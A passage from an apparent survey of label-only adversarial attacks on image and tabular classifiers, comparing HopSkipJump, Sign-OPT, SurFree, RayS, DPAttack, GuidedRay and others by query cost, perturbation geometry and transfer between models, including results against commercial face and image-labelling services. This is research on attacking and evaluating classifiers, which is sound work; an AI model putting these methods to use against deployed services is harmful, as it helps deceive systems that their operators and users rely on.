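Li and colleagues also attacked two commercial face services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, with one pair of images for each. These services accept 8-bit images, and HopSkipJump's usual probes are so small that rounding would erase them. An attacker can instead use probes large enough to remain after rounding, round each one before sending it, and average the rounded changes. After about 6,100 queries to Face++, the mean squared change was 0.0144 for HopSkipJump and 0.0026 for the low-frequency version of QEBA.

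### Searching over directions

The other approach describes a perturbation by its direction, a vector v of length 1, and measures how far the attacker must go that way. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, write this distance as

g(v) = min{r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y}

where F is the model, x is now the original image and y is its correct label. The smallest value of g over all directions is the minimum distance. For a flat boundary at distance a, g(v) = a/(v·n), which is smallest when v is the normal.

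This turns a problem about yes-or-no answers into one about a number that usually changes smoothly with v. An attack called OPT measures g(v) by binary search, which can reach any precision, then changes v slightly, measures again, and estimates which direction reduces g fastest. Its weakness is that each measurement needs its own binary search. In Chen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, OPT's median untargeted distance was 33.60 after 1,000 queries, 13.91 after 5,000 and 5.26 after 20,000. This was smaller than the Boundary Attack's distance after 1,000 and 5,000 queries but larger after 20,000. HopSkipJump's distance was well below both at all three points.

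Sign-OPT avoids most of the binary searches by testing only whether g rises or falls. Once g(v) is known, the attack nudges v in a random direction u and queries the point at distance g(v) along the new line. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer along the new line, so g has fallen; otherwise, g has risen. One query therefore gives the sign of the change. Sign-OPT typically collects 200 such signs, adds up the random directions weighted by their signs, and moves v in the opposite direction to the sum.

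Sign-OPT's calculation is nearly the same as HopSkipJump's. Both attacks query points close to the boundary and add up random directions with weights of +1 or −1, so their accuracy has the same limit. With 200 probes and 150,528 dimensions, the expected cosine is about 0.03. The attacks differ mainly in what they do next. HopSkipJump steps into the misclassified region and searches back to the boundary, while Sign-OPT changes the direction of its search line and measures the distance to the boundary again.

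### Searching within planes

In *SurFree*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer argue that estimating the normal wastes queries when the budget is small. While HopSkipJump and QEBA collect their probes, the best adversarial image doesn't improve, so a plot of distance against queries has long flat stretches. SurFree makes no such estimates and instead tries many directions quickly.

Each trial takes place in a plane that contains the original image, the current boundary point and one random sideways direction. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the closest boundary point in the plane must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point. Turning by an angle θ from the current direction and shrinking the distance from D, its current value, to D·cos θ gives a point on this circle.

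SurFree tests a few angles on the circle, alternating between the two sides and starting with the largest, which is initially 30 degrees. Once an angle produces a wrong label, SurFree uses binary search to look for the largest angle that still does. If every test fails, it draws another direction. Each new direction is perpendicular to the last 100, to avoid repeating the same search.

By the same arithmetic, this should work well early in the attack. At the start, the perturbation is typically no better aligned with the normal than the new sideways direction is, so the best turn in the plane is around 45 degrees and would cut the distance by about 29%. Later, when the perturbation extends 1 unit along the normal and 3 parallel to the boundary, the best turn in a typical plane would cut the distance by only about 0.003%.

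Maho and colleagues compared the attacks on 350 ImageNet images and a ResNet-18, starting each attack from the same adversarial images. After 500 queries, SurFree had found adversarial versions within an L2 distance of 10 for 44% of the images, against 32% for QEBA and 13% for HopSkipJump. After 2,000 queries, the figures were 73%, 69% and 40%. QEBA overtook SurFree at around 3,750 queries, and by 10,000 its mean distance was 2.09, against 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump with a smaller starting batch of 10 probes. Part of SurFree's early lead comes from drawing its directions from smooth patterns fitted to the image, rather than from its geometry. When it used plain pixel noise instead, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.22 to 17.20.

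### Faster search along rays

In December 2025, Xu and colleagues added momentum to Sign-OPT in an attack called ARS-OPT, which keeps both the current direction and a running record of past moves. In each round, it mixes these two vectors to predict where the search is heading, and estimates the gradient of g at the predicted direction instead of the current one. It updates the direction with a smaller version of this estimate and the record with a much larger one, scaled up to equal the true gradient on average.

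Xu and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the gap between the direction found by an idealised form of their attack and the best direction shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Their bound for Sign-OPT is (ln T)/T. Both results assume that g is smooth and convex. Convexity fails even for a flat boundary, because g depends on a vector's direction but not its length. The theorem gives a reason to try momentum, but evidence that the attack works has to come from experiments.

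They tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and two networks, the convolutional Inception-v4 and a transformer called Swin. These are mean L2 distances, some of them for a version of ARS-OPT that draws its probes from a subspace of 56 × 56 × 3 dimensions:

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Inception-v4, targeted, 20,000 | Swin, untargeted, 2,000 / 10,000 queries | Swin, targeted, 20,000 |
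|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 / 11.65 | 19.52 | 45.86 / 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 16.54 / 3.66 | 9.25 | 31.11 / 7.02 | 8.91 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 / 8.79 | 16.28 | 53.40 / 9.90 | 19.95 |
| SurFree | 38.48 / 13.82 | 23.15 | 34.28 / 13.06 | 18.73 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 / 9.30 | 12.69 | 41.91 / 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT, subspace | 25.02 / 3.92 | 7.38 | 23.04 / 3.99 | 3.79 |

Momentum helped in three of the four cases. Plain ARS-OPT ended with shorter perturbations than Sign-OPT in both targeted tests and in the untargeted test on Swin, but slightly longer ones in the untargeted test on Inception-v4. The subspace made a bigger difference, more than halving the perturbation length in that last test. QEBA, which is years older and has no momentum, still did a little better there.

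The transformer CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, was harder to fool. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, the mean distance was 24.02 for plain ARS-OPT and 35.71 for Sign-OPT.

The ranking of the older attacks also varies between comparisons. SurFree did better than HopSkipJump after 10,000 queries in Maho and colleagues' comparison but worse in this one. The two groups used different networks and settings, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

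### Searching over sign patterns

An attacker who measures perturbations by the L∞ norm has far fewer directions worth trying. If the boundary is flat and no input value may change by more than ε, the most effective perturbation changes every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of the matching component of the boundary's normal. The best direction is therefore a list of d signs, one per input value. Successful gradient attacks with an L∞ budget often end at such a pattern too, even though the boundaries of deep networks are curved.

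RayS searches these sign patterns directly. It starts with all plus signs and measures the distance to the boundary by binary search. It then flips the signs in one half of the image's list of values and keeps the change if the distance falls. After trying the other half, it moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. It has no step size to tune and doesn't estimate a gradient. Large blocks can work because neighbouring pixels often need the same sign. The attack seldom reaches individual pixels. After 4,094 flips, the blocks of a 150,528-value photograph are still about 74 values long.

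*GuidedRay* (September 2026) includes an untargeted test against a DenseNet-121 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L∞ limit of 0.03. RayS succeeded on 47.9% of the images within 500 queries and on 93.4% within 5,000. HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.3% and 19.2%, and Sign-OPT on 4.7% and 7.8%.

The gap is probably not as wide as it looks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, HopSkipJump's median L∞ distance on ImageNet after 5,000 queries was 0.017, so at least half of its adversarial images were within 0.03 of the originals. Differences in the network and images could explain some of the gap, but the later test may also have used settings that suit HopSkipJump poorly.

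Liu and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. They used 200 ImageNet images, a ResNet-50 and a looser L∞ limit of 0.05, about 13 steps on the 8-bit scale. HopSkipJump's success rate in their test hardly moved between 500 and 5,000 queries, which is strange for an attack that normally improves steadily. The percentages of images on which each attack succeeded were:

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
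|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| RayS | 16.5 | 25.0 | 70.5 | 89.5 | 100 |
| ADBA | 22.5 | 49.5 | 87.5 | 93.5 | 100 |
| DPAttack | 55.0 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 97.5 | 100 |

ADBA is a variant of RayS that saves queries by comparing two sign patterns directly instead of measuring the distance to the decision boundary along each. DPAttack, from January 2026, is Liu and colleagues' own method, and most of its advantage comes in the first 100 queries.

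DPAttack starts from a better pattern, which it builds without any queries. It measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across the original image, generates noise with the same mix of frequencies, and keeps only the signs. On a ResNet-50, the average L∞ distance to the boundary along such a pattern was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for RayS's all-plus pattern and 0.363 for Gaussian noise. For many images, the starting distance is therefore already close to the 0.05 limit.

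The attack then flips whole runs of identical signs instead of dividing the image into equal blocks. A photograph has roughly 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the scale of the noise, so there are far fewer runs to flip than pixel values.

Liu and colleagues analyse how well DPAttack and earlier methods can match the signs of the gradient. Under their bound, an attacker who picks sign patterns at random for a CIFAR-10 image could need about 1.5 × 10¹³ of them to have an even chance of finding one whose cosine with the gradient is at least 0.1. They then show that RayS's block search can approach the gradient's sign pattern if it doesn't choose too many poor blocks. For DPAttack, they prove that the expected share of correct signs is at least as high as with equal blocks, provided that neighbouring gradient signs tend to agree and the starting pattern is slightly better than chance.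 These results concern agreement with the gradient and don't guarantee an adversarial example within a given number of queries.

DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services: Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. At the 0.05 limit, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, depending on the service, compared with 33% to 83% for ADBA. DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. Adversarially trained networks, which see adversarial examples during training, were harder to attack. On one such ImageNet network, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of the images within 1,000 queries and RayS on 44.5%.

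### Reaching a chosen label

RayS does badly in targeted attacks because its starting pattern is unrelated to the target class. In *GuidedRay*'s ImageNet test, RayS never reached the chosen label within 5,000 queries, even with an L∞ limit of 0.2. GuidedRay makes its starting pattern by subtracting the original image from an image of the target class and keeping the sign of each difference. It also rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the target image to produce more patterns, and tests each one with a single query. Once a pattern gives the target label, GuidedRay switches to RayS's block search.

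On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of 1,000 images within 5,000 queries. Bounce, another attack that estimates the normal, succeeded on 69.5%, HopSkipJump on 51.8% and RayS on 38.9%. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% and HopSkipJump on 35.5%. That limit is 51 steps on the 8-bit scale, a change that people could easily see. GuidedRay's ImageNet success rate rose to 77.4% when it could draw on 30 target images instead of one. Against two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks, GuidedRay's success rate was only 5.7%, although no other attack in that test exceeded 1.3%.

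GuidedRay helps by finding a starting direction, which is seldom difficult in an untargeted attack. In the untargeted ImageNet test, GuidedRay and RayS performed almost the same.

Two of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. On ImageNet, a pattern taken from a target image reached the target class in 10.1% of cases when the researchers scanned 200 distances along the line. Yet 47.2% of such patterns passed the single-query test, which checks only one distance. The scan forced pixel values into the valid range, but the formula for the single-query test does not, so some of the points that passed may not have been valid images.

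### Attacks on tables of data

Rows in a table are harder to change smoothly than photographs because some features, such as the type of employment in a credit application, can take only a few values. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the boundary search to such data. The attack ranks the features with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and changes the influential ones first. It changes numbers, such as income, by small amounts and switches categories to another permitted value. Once the label is wrong, the attack uses a binary search to find the boundary, then moves features back towards their original values one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.

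Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models, including decision trees, the boosted-tree methods XGBoost and CatBoost, and the transformer TabPFN, on five datasets. Targeted attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time for every combination of model and dataset. They were capped at 10 iterations and took between 3 and 10 on average.

These numbers can't be compared with the query counts for image attacks. One iteration may use several queries, and calculating SHAP values usually requires many more evaluations of the model, which the iteration count doesn't include. Some of the target models were also inaccurate to begin with. RoBERTa, a language model, classified only 22.5% of the tic-tac-toe boards correctly before fine-tuning.

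It is also unclear how many of the altered rows are adversarial examples. In the Balance-Scale dataset, four numbers give the weight and distance on each side of a scale, and the label records which way the scale tips. Changing those numbers can change the correct label as well as the model's prediction.

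## Which way the perturbations point

Researchers usually rank label-only attacks by how short their perturbations are. The closer a perturbation's length is to the minimum distance to the queried model's boundary, the more directly it must point at that boundary.

### Length and direction on a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary is flat. Let r* be the minimum distance and r the length of a perturbation that ends exactly on the boundary. Whatever else the perturbation does, it has to cover the distance r* along the normal. Its component along the boundary then has length √(r² − r*²), by Pythagoras, and the cosine of its angle with the normal is

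cos θ = r*/r

The share of the squared length that runs along the boundary is 1 − (r*/r)².

| Length, as a multiple of the minimum distance | Cosine with the normal | Angle | Share of squared length along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.99 | 8° | 2% |
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 25° | 17% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 60° | 75% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 84° | 99% |

A perturbation only slightly longer than the minimum can have a large sideways component. At 1.1 times the minimum distance, the component along the boundary is 46% as long as the component along the normal.

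### Random directions in many dimensions

An attacker who knows nothing about the boundary can only pick a direction at random. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) analysed a more general case, in which the attacker picks a random m-dimensional subspace and then finds the shortest perturbation inside it. If the boundary curves little, that perturbation is about √(d/m) times as long as the minimum distance.

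When the boundary is flat, the best direction in a subspace is the projection of the normal onto that subspace. Projecting the unit normal onto a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space keeps, on average, a fraction m/d of its squared length. The projection's length, which is also the cosine of the angle between the best direction and the normal, is therefore about √(m/d). This cosine equals r*/r, where r* is the distance to the boundary along the normal and r is the distance along the best direction in the subspace, so r ≈ r*·√(d/m).

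With m = 1, the attacker has a single random line. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the factor is √150,528, or about 388. The length needed varies a lot from line to line because some lines run almost parallel to the boundary, and half of them need more than about 1.5 times the length this factor gives.

With m = 0.01d, the attacker has 1,505 random dimensions and the factor is only 10. About 99% of the perturbation's squared length still runs along the boundary. If the minimum distance is tiny, ten times that distance may be too small to see. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that a classifier highly vulnerable to the worst perturbation is also vulnerable to noise that is "overwhelmingly random and only mildly adversarial".

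For curved boundaries, they need a limit on the bending. At each point on the boundary between two classes, imagine the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the radius of the smallest such ball, taken over every point and both sides. A flat boundary has κ = 0. The condition, for each competing class k whose boundary is reasonably close, is

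κ·r_k ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/d)

where r_k is the distance to the boundary with that class and ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. Corners where several boundaries meet do not count, because the condition applies to each pair of classes separately. When it holds, the √(d/m) law is right to within a factor of about 1.5 for large m.

For m = 0.01d, this condition requires the smallest ball to have a radius at least 500 times the distance to the boundary. For m = 1 and an ordinary photograph, the radius must be more than 750,000 times that distance.

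The law nevertheless did well in tests on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. Fawzi and colleagues measured the shortest perturbation in a random subspace, divided it by the shortest one in the full space, and compared the result with √(d/m). For subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions, the average ratio was never more than 10% above the prediction. On VGG-19, with a hundredth of the dimensions, it was 4% above, with a standard deviation of 8%. On MNIST the standard deviation was 34%, which is to be expected because a hundredth of the dimensions is only about eight.

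Both lengths come from a method similar to DeepFool, so an error that inflated both by the same factor would not show up when they are compared. The numerical comparison also goes no lower than a hundredth of the dimensions and does not include the case of a single random line.

### Searches that stop early

Figures from other experiments give a rough check on the single-line case. Liu and colleagues measured the median L2 distance to a ResNet-50's boundary as 46.7 in the direction of Gaussian noise, 48.6 for uniform noise and 54.2 for a random image from another class. The minimum distance can be estimated from the boundary-following gradient attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, which had a median distance of 0.13 on 1,000 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50. Multiplying 0.13 by 388 gives about 50. The agreement is partly luck, since the experiments used different images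 and the spread for a single line is wide, but the law clearly predicts the right scale.

A search that starts from noise therefore begins with a perturbation that runs almost entirely along the boundary. The lengths that Chen and colleagues report at different query counts show roughly how long this lasts. The cosines below use their median untargeted lengths for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, take 0.13 as the minimum distance, and treat the boundary as flat:

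| Attack and queries | Median length | Estimated cosine with the normal | Share of squared length along the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, 1,000 | 36.86 | 0.0035 | 99.999% |
| Boundary Attack, 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.048 | 99.8% |
| HopSkipJump, 1,000 | 9.75 | 0.013 | 99.98% |
| HopSkipJump, 20,000 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 98% |

After 1,000 queries, the Boundary Attack's perturbation is barely better aligned with the normal to the decision boundary than a random direction, whose cosine with the normal is typically 0.0026. After 20,000 queries, it is about 18 times better aligned than a random direction but still almost perpendicular to the normal. HopSkipJump's perturbation gets closer to the normal, but Chen and colleagues say that the attack had not converged on ImageNet even after 25,000 queries.

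These numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude. They combine a minimum distance from one set of images with lengths from another, and a boundary 0.13 units away is unlikely to stay flat for 37 units. A safer estimate uses only Chen and colleagues' results. HopSkipJump's perturbation cannot be shorter than the minimum distance, so its length is an upper bound on r*. On this estimate, at least 90% of the squared length of the Boundary Attack's typical perturbation ran along the boundary after 20,000 queries on ImageNet, and at least 77% did on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. On MNIST, the two attacks reached almost the same length, so we can learn little about the direction there with this method.

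It is roughly true that label-only attacks on photographs produce perturbations that are mostly noise when the budget is a few thousand queries. The term "noise" is less accurate for targeted attacks, because the sideways component starts out as the difference between two real images. In Brendel and colleagues' run from the dalmatian to the tiger cat, much of the early perturbation was left over from the dalmatian image.

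### Searches that run to convergence

The objection weakens as the search goes on. On ResNet-50, where the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, its median squared distance per input value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ for DeepFool. If DeepFool found the minimum distance and the boundary was flat, the ratio of the two, 0.75, is the squared cosine of the angle between the Boundary Attack's perturbation and the normal. That angle is then about 30 degrees, and 25% of the perturbation's squared length lies along the boundary. The same calculation gives 34% for VGG-19 and 20% for Inception-v3.

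The 25% figure is only a rough guide. Rounding alone allows anything from about 21% to 29%. More seriously, a ratio of medians can differ from the ratio for a typical image. Suppose three images have squared minimum distances of 1, 3 and 4, and an attack finds squared distances of 3, 3 and 4. Both medians are 3, which suggests no sideways component, yet two-thirds of the squared length of the first image's perturbation runs along the boundary.

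DeepFool also only approximates the minimum distance. On CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack's median was slightly below DeepFool's, so the formula gives a cosine greater than 1, which is impossible. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports a much larger error on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. DeepFool's perturbations had a median L2 length of 0.31, compared with 0.09 for the paper's improved attack and 0.10 for three others.

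DeepFool seems to have done better in Brendel and colleagues' test, where its median L2 length works out at 0.106 and the Boundary Attack's at 0.123. If the true minimum distance was nearer 0.09, the share along the boundary rises from 25% to about 46%. The two experiments may have used different weights and images, so only a rough estimate is possible. A converged Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 probably leaves roughly a quarter to a half of its squared length along the boundary, far less than the 99.8% estimated for a search stopped at 20,000 queries.

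Full alignment can be slow even for an attacker who knows the exact normal at every step. For this idealised case, Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the cosine and 1. At best, the limit shrinks slightly more slowly than 1/√t after t rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds. The actual gap may close faster than the limit.

### Curved boundaries

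Several attacks assume that the boundary is nearly flat. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) names GeoDA as one of the first to make this assumption for untargeted attacks. qFool, the method in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019), also relies on it. It reaches the boundary with a random perturbation, estimates the normal there, and then searches from the original image in the estimated direction. This works only if the normal at a fairly arbitrary boundary point is close to the normal at the boundary point nearest the original image.

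A round boundary shows how much bending matters. Let the boundary be a sphere of radius R. If the region with the correct label is the inside of the sphere, the cosine between a perturbation and the normal at its endpoint is

cos θ = r*/r + (r² − r*²)/(2Rr)

If the wrong label is on the inside instead, the plus sign becomes a minus. For a perturbation of twice the minimum distance, a flat boundary gives a cosine of 0.5. If R is 10 times the minimum distance, the cosine is 0.575 or 0.425, depending on which way the boundary bends. If R is twice the minimum distance, the cosine is 0.875 or 0.125, and the share of the perturbation's squared length that lies along the boundary is 23% or 98% instead of 75%. The flat-boundary formula is reliable only when the perturbation is short compared with R, and it can give a cosine that is too high or too low.

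*CGBA* (2023) similarly argues that the qFool and GeoDA attacks become less effective when the boundary is curved enough. CGBA estimates the normal but searches for the boundary along a semicircle instead of a straight line, and has a separate version for highly curved boundaries.

Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through real decision boundaries and saw very little bending except at corners where different classes met. In some slices, the bending was slight enough to meet their condition for m = 0.001d. However, a slice shows bending in only one direction along the boundary, and there are more than 150,000 such directions for a photograph.

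Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured something closer to worst-case curvature. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, they divided the largest second derivative, in absolute value, by the length of the gradient. The average was 74 for a standard network and between 1.7 and 4.3 for two adversarially trained ones. With a minimum distance of about 0.09, a curvature of 74 would make κ·r* about 6.7, thousands of times more than Fawzi and colleagues' condition allows at m = 0.01d. The comparison is loose because the 74 measures the curvature of the network's output rather than of the boundary itself.

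Both results can be true if the boundary bends sharply in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. A random subspace would largely miss those few directions, so the √(d/m) law would hold even though its proof does not apply. But an attack that has followed the boundary for a million queries is no longer moving in a random subspace, so the law's success is weaker evidence that the boundary is flat where such an attack ends up.

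### Several closest points

The formula r*/r also fails when the boundary has more than one locally closest point. A search may end at one that is farther away than the global minimum. The resulting perturbation is longer than necessary, but it still meets the boundary at a right angle, so it has no component along the boundary there.

This probably happened in Brendel and colleagues' ten runs on one image, which converged to two different minima at similar distances. A second local minimum explains any extra length at the farther one better than sideways motion does, because on a flat boundary the search could have kept sliding towards the closer point. The formula would still attribute that extra length to sideways motion.

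The ten runs are also the best evidence that a converged perturbation is not mostly noise. Random sideways components would differ from run to run, but these runs reached only two minima. If two runs reached the same flat stretch of boundary with independent sideways components, those components would be almost perpendicular, and the cosine between the two perturbations would be (r*/r)². That is 0.75 for the ResNet-50 estimate above and about 0.002 for a search stopped at 20,000 queries. An attacker who sees only labels could therefore judge how far a search has converged by running it twice and computing the cosine. Brendel and colleagues published pictures of their perturbations but not the cosines between them.

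Perpendicular directions offer another way to detect bending or extra boundaries. The squared cosines between mutually perpendicular directions and the normal add up to at most 1, so if the boundary is flat, at least one of any k such directions must need a perturbation at least √k times the minimum distance. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searches for sets of perpendicular directions around 100 CIFAR-10 images in two ResNets. The search begins with the direction of the closest boundary and adds perpendicular directions that reach a boundary at increasing distances. A single flat boundary could not explain k of these directions all reaching a boundary at less than √k times the minimum distance.

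### Measured angles

An attacker with the network's weights can measure the angle between a perturbation and the gradient by scaling the perturbation until it ends on the boundary and computing the gradient there. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the cosine of this angle for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 networks. It was 0.89 on LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 on a ResNet-18 and 0.21 on WRN-28-10, a larger network. Even an attack with full access to gradients can therefore produce perturbations that run mostly along the boundary.

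Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, corrects for this. It uses DeepFool to reach the boundary, keeps only the part of the perturbation along the boundary's normal at that point, and repeats. This raised the cosines to 0.92, 0.72 and 0.80.

The WRN-28-10 results also allow a test of the flat-boundary formula. The median perturbation length was 0.26 for DeepFool and 0.09 for SuperDeepFool, so the formula gives DeepFool a cosine of at most 0.35, but the measured value was 0.21. SuperDeepFool's perturbations were the shortest of any attack in that comparison, yet their cosine of 0.80 leaves 36% of the squared length along the boundary. Either even shorter perturbations exist or the normal turns quickly near the endpoint. For both attacks, estimates from length alone overstated the perturbations' alignment with the normal, which suggests that the 25% estimate for the Boundary Attack is more likely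 too low than too high.

*Persistent Classification* (2024) draws straight lines between pairs of images and measures the angle at which each line crosses the boundary. Lines from test images to their adversarial versions were closer to perpendicular to the boundary than lines between two ordinary test images, but they were not perpendicular.

None of these measurements covers the finished perturbation of a label-only attack. Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJump's estimates of the normal with the true gradient on CIFAR-10, but each estimate only determines the next step. The finished perturbation is the sum of the starting direction and all the steps that follow. For a network whose weights are public, measuring the angle between this perturbation and the true gradient would take one line search and one gradient per image.

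## What transfer means and what has been measured

Knowing how a perturbation meets the first model's boundary is not enough to tell whether it will fool another model. Researchers have directly tested transfer for only a few query-based attacks, and their results are hard to compare because they count success differently.

### Four questions about one perturbation

Suppose that two models, F₁ and F₂, both give an image x its correct label y, and that an attack on F₁ finds a perturbation δ that changes F₁'s label. There are at least four things to ask about F₂:

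1. Does the finished example fool it, so that F₂(x + δ) ≠ y? This is transfer in the ordinary sense.
2. Does it return the same wrong label as F₁? This is same-label transfer. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, call it targeted transfer, though elsewhere that term often means that the second model returns a label the attacker chose in advance.
3. Would a longer perturbation in the same direction fool it, so that F₂(x + sδ) ≠ y for some s greater than 1? This is directional transfer.
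4. Does δ fool it more often than random noise of the same length?

An invented example in two dimensions shows how the answers can differ. Both models label the original, at (0, 0), a cat. F₁ returns "dog" wherever x₁ is at least 1, and F₂ returns "fox" wherever x₁ is at least 1.2. An attack on F₁ finishes at (1.01, 0), just past F₁'s boundary. F₂ still returns "cat" there, so the perturbation does not transfer. Lengthening the perturbation by 20% moves the endpoint to (1.212, 0), where F₂ returns "fox", so the direction transfers even though F₂'s wrong label differs from F₁'s.

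Random noise of length 1.212 would cross F₂'s boundary about 4.5% of the time, because it would have to point within about 8 degrees of the normal. It would almost never point that close to the normal in the many dimensions of a photograph. A researcher who tested only the finished example would record a failure and miss that the two boundaries are parallel.

A test of directional transfer needs a limit on s, because moving far enough in almost any direction, even a random one, leads to a wrong label. A fair test would compare the distance to F₂'s boundary along δ with the distance along random directions.

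### What goes into a transfer rate

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports two rates for how often the same attacks fool a second model. The transfer rate is calculated only over examples that fooled the first model, while the error rate is calculated over every example the attack produced. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images fools the first model on 600 of them. If 240 of those 600 examples also fool the second model, along with 20 of the 400 that failed on the first, the transfer rate is 40% (240 of 600) and the error rate is 26% (260 of 1,000).

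For a Boundary Attack with no distance limit, the two rates are the same, because the search always keeps an image that fools the first model. They differ when the attack must also keep the perturbation below a certain size. An attack that rarely meets the limit may then have a fairly high transfer rate based on a small and unusually easy set of images.

Researchers also differ on how to use the second model's label for the original image. Katzir and Elovici compare it with the model's label for the adversarial example, so an image that gets the same wrong label both times does not count as a success. Other studies require both models to label the original correctly. A study that does neither counts the second model's ordinary mistakes as transfer.

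Swapping the source and target models can also change how well adversarial examples transfer. *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (2022) tested a query attack on 200 ImageNet images that a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 both classified correctly, and found that examples transferred better from the ResNet-50 to the VGG-16 than in the reverse direction.

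Same-label transfer depends heavily on the number of labels. If there are only two, any example that fools both models gets the same wrong label from each. With 1,000 labels, the models are much less likely to agree by chance. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) took 1,000 images from each of several gradient attacks on an Inception-v3, a network that usually has 1,000 labels, and tried them on four other networks. Most of the targeted attacks transferred in fewer than 0.5% of cases.

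### HopSkipJump examples on 100 retrained networks

Katzir and Elovici made the most detailed study of how perturbations from a boundary-following search transfer. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, then used HopSkipJump against it to make 100 different adversarial examples from each of 1,000 randomly chosen test images. They then trained 100 more networks with the same architecture, algorithm and training data, changing only the random starting weights. For each of the 100,000 examples, they recorded the share of these networks that it fooled.

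They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 101 VGG-19 networks, one as the first model and 100 as second models. This time they used 100 source images, again with 100 examples of each. The averages were:

| Dataset and network | Transfer | Same-label transfer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 8% | 2% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 36% | 23% |

Katzir and Elovici say that around 30% to 70% of examples transferred in earlier studies, which ran gradient attacks on a surrogate. Their own transfer rate is far below that range on MNIST and near the bottom of it on CIFAR-10. Both rates are low given that the second models differed from the first only in their starting weights. An attacker facing an unknown system would seldom have a surrogate that similar to the target.

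When the second network was fooled, it returned the same wrong label about 64% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 25% of the time on MNIST, calculated by dividing one column by the other. Picking one of the nine wrong labels at random would give 11%. That figure is easy to exceed, though, because a network that mislabels a cat is more likely to call it a dog than a truck.

A real label-only attack has to estimate the normal to the decision boundary from labels. Katzir and Elovici owned the first model, so they saved time by computing the exact gradient at each boundary point instead. Errors in estimating the normal therefore cannot explain the low transfer rates.

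These results come from a gradient attack that follows HopSkipJump's path. The original HopSkipJump might transfer less because its steps are noisier, but Katzir and Elovici did not run it for comparison.

Even with exact normals, the perturbations might fail to transfer for other reasons. The perturbations end very close to the first model's boundary, which is one reason the researchers chose HopSkipJump. The finished perturbation may also contain some of the starting image, because the researchers' version of the search stops when it finds a suitable perturbation or runs out of rounds. The researchers don't report the perturbations' lengths, so readers can't estimate how much of each one ran along the boundary.

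### Most of the variation comes from the image

Examples made from the same image tended to transfer about equally well. On MNIST, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.02 on average among examples of one image and 0.18 among all examples. On CIFAR-10, the two figures were 0.19 and 0.45. Comparing the squares of these figures suggests that differences between perturbations of the same image made up roughly 1% of the total variance on MNIST and 18% on CIFAR-10, with the rest coming from differences between images.

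The overall standard deviation of 0.45 for CIFAR-10 is surprisingly large. Rates that average 0.36 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.48, and only if every example fools either all of the second networks or none of them. Most of the CIFAR-10 examples must therefore have fooled nearly all of the networks or hardly any. Katzir and Elovici describe perfect transfer as extremely rare, which can also be true if the successful examples fooled most of the 100 networks but seldom every one. In that case, the average of 36% does not mean that a typical example had about a one-in-three chance of fooling each network.

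The spread between images also limits how precise the averages are. The CIFAR-10 experiment had 10,000 examples but only 100 source images, so its average could easily be off by 8 percentage points in either direction. For MNIST, with 1,000 images, the margin is about 1 point. These margins cover only the choice of images and leave out variation between first models, because each average rests on a single one.

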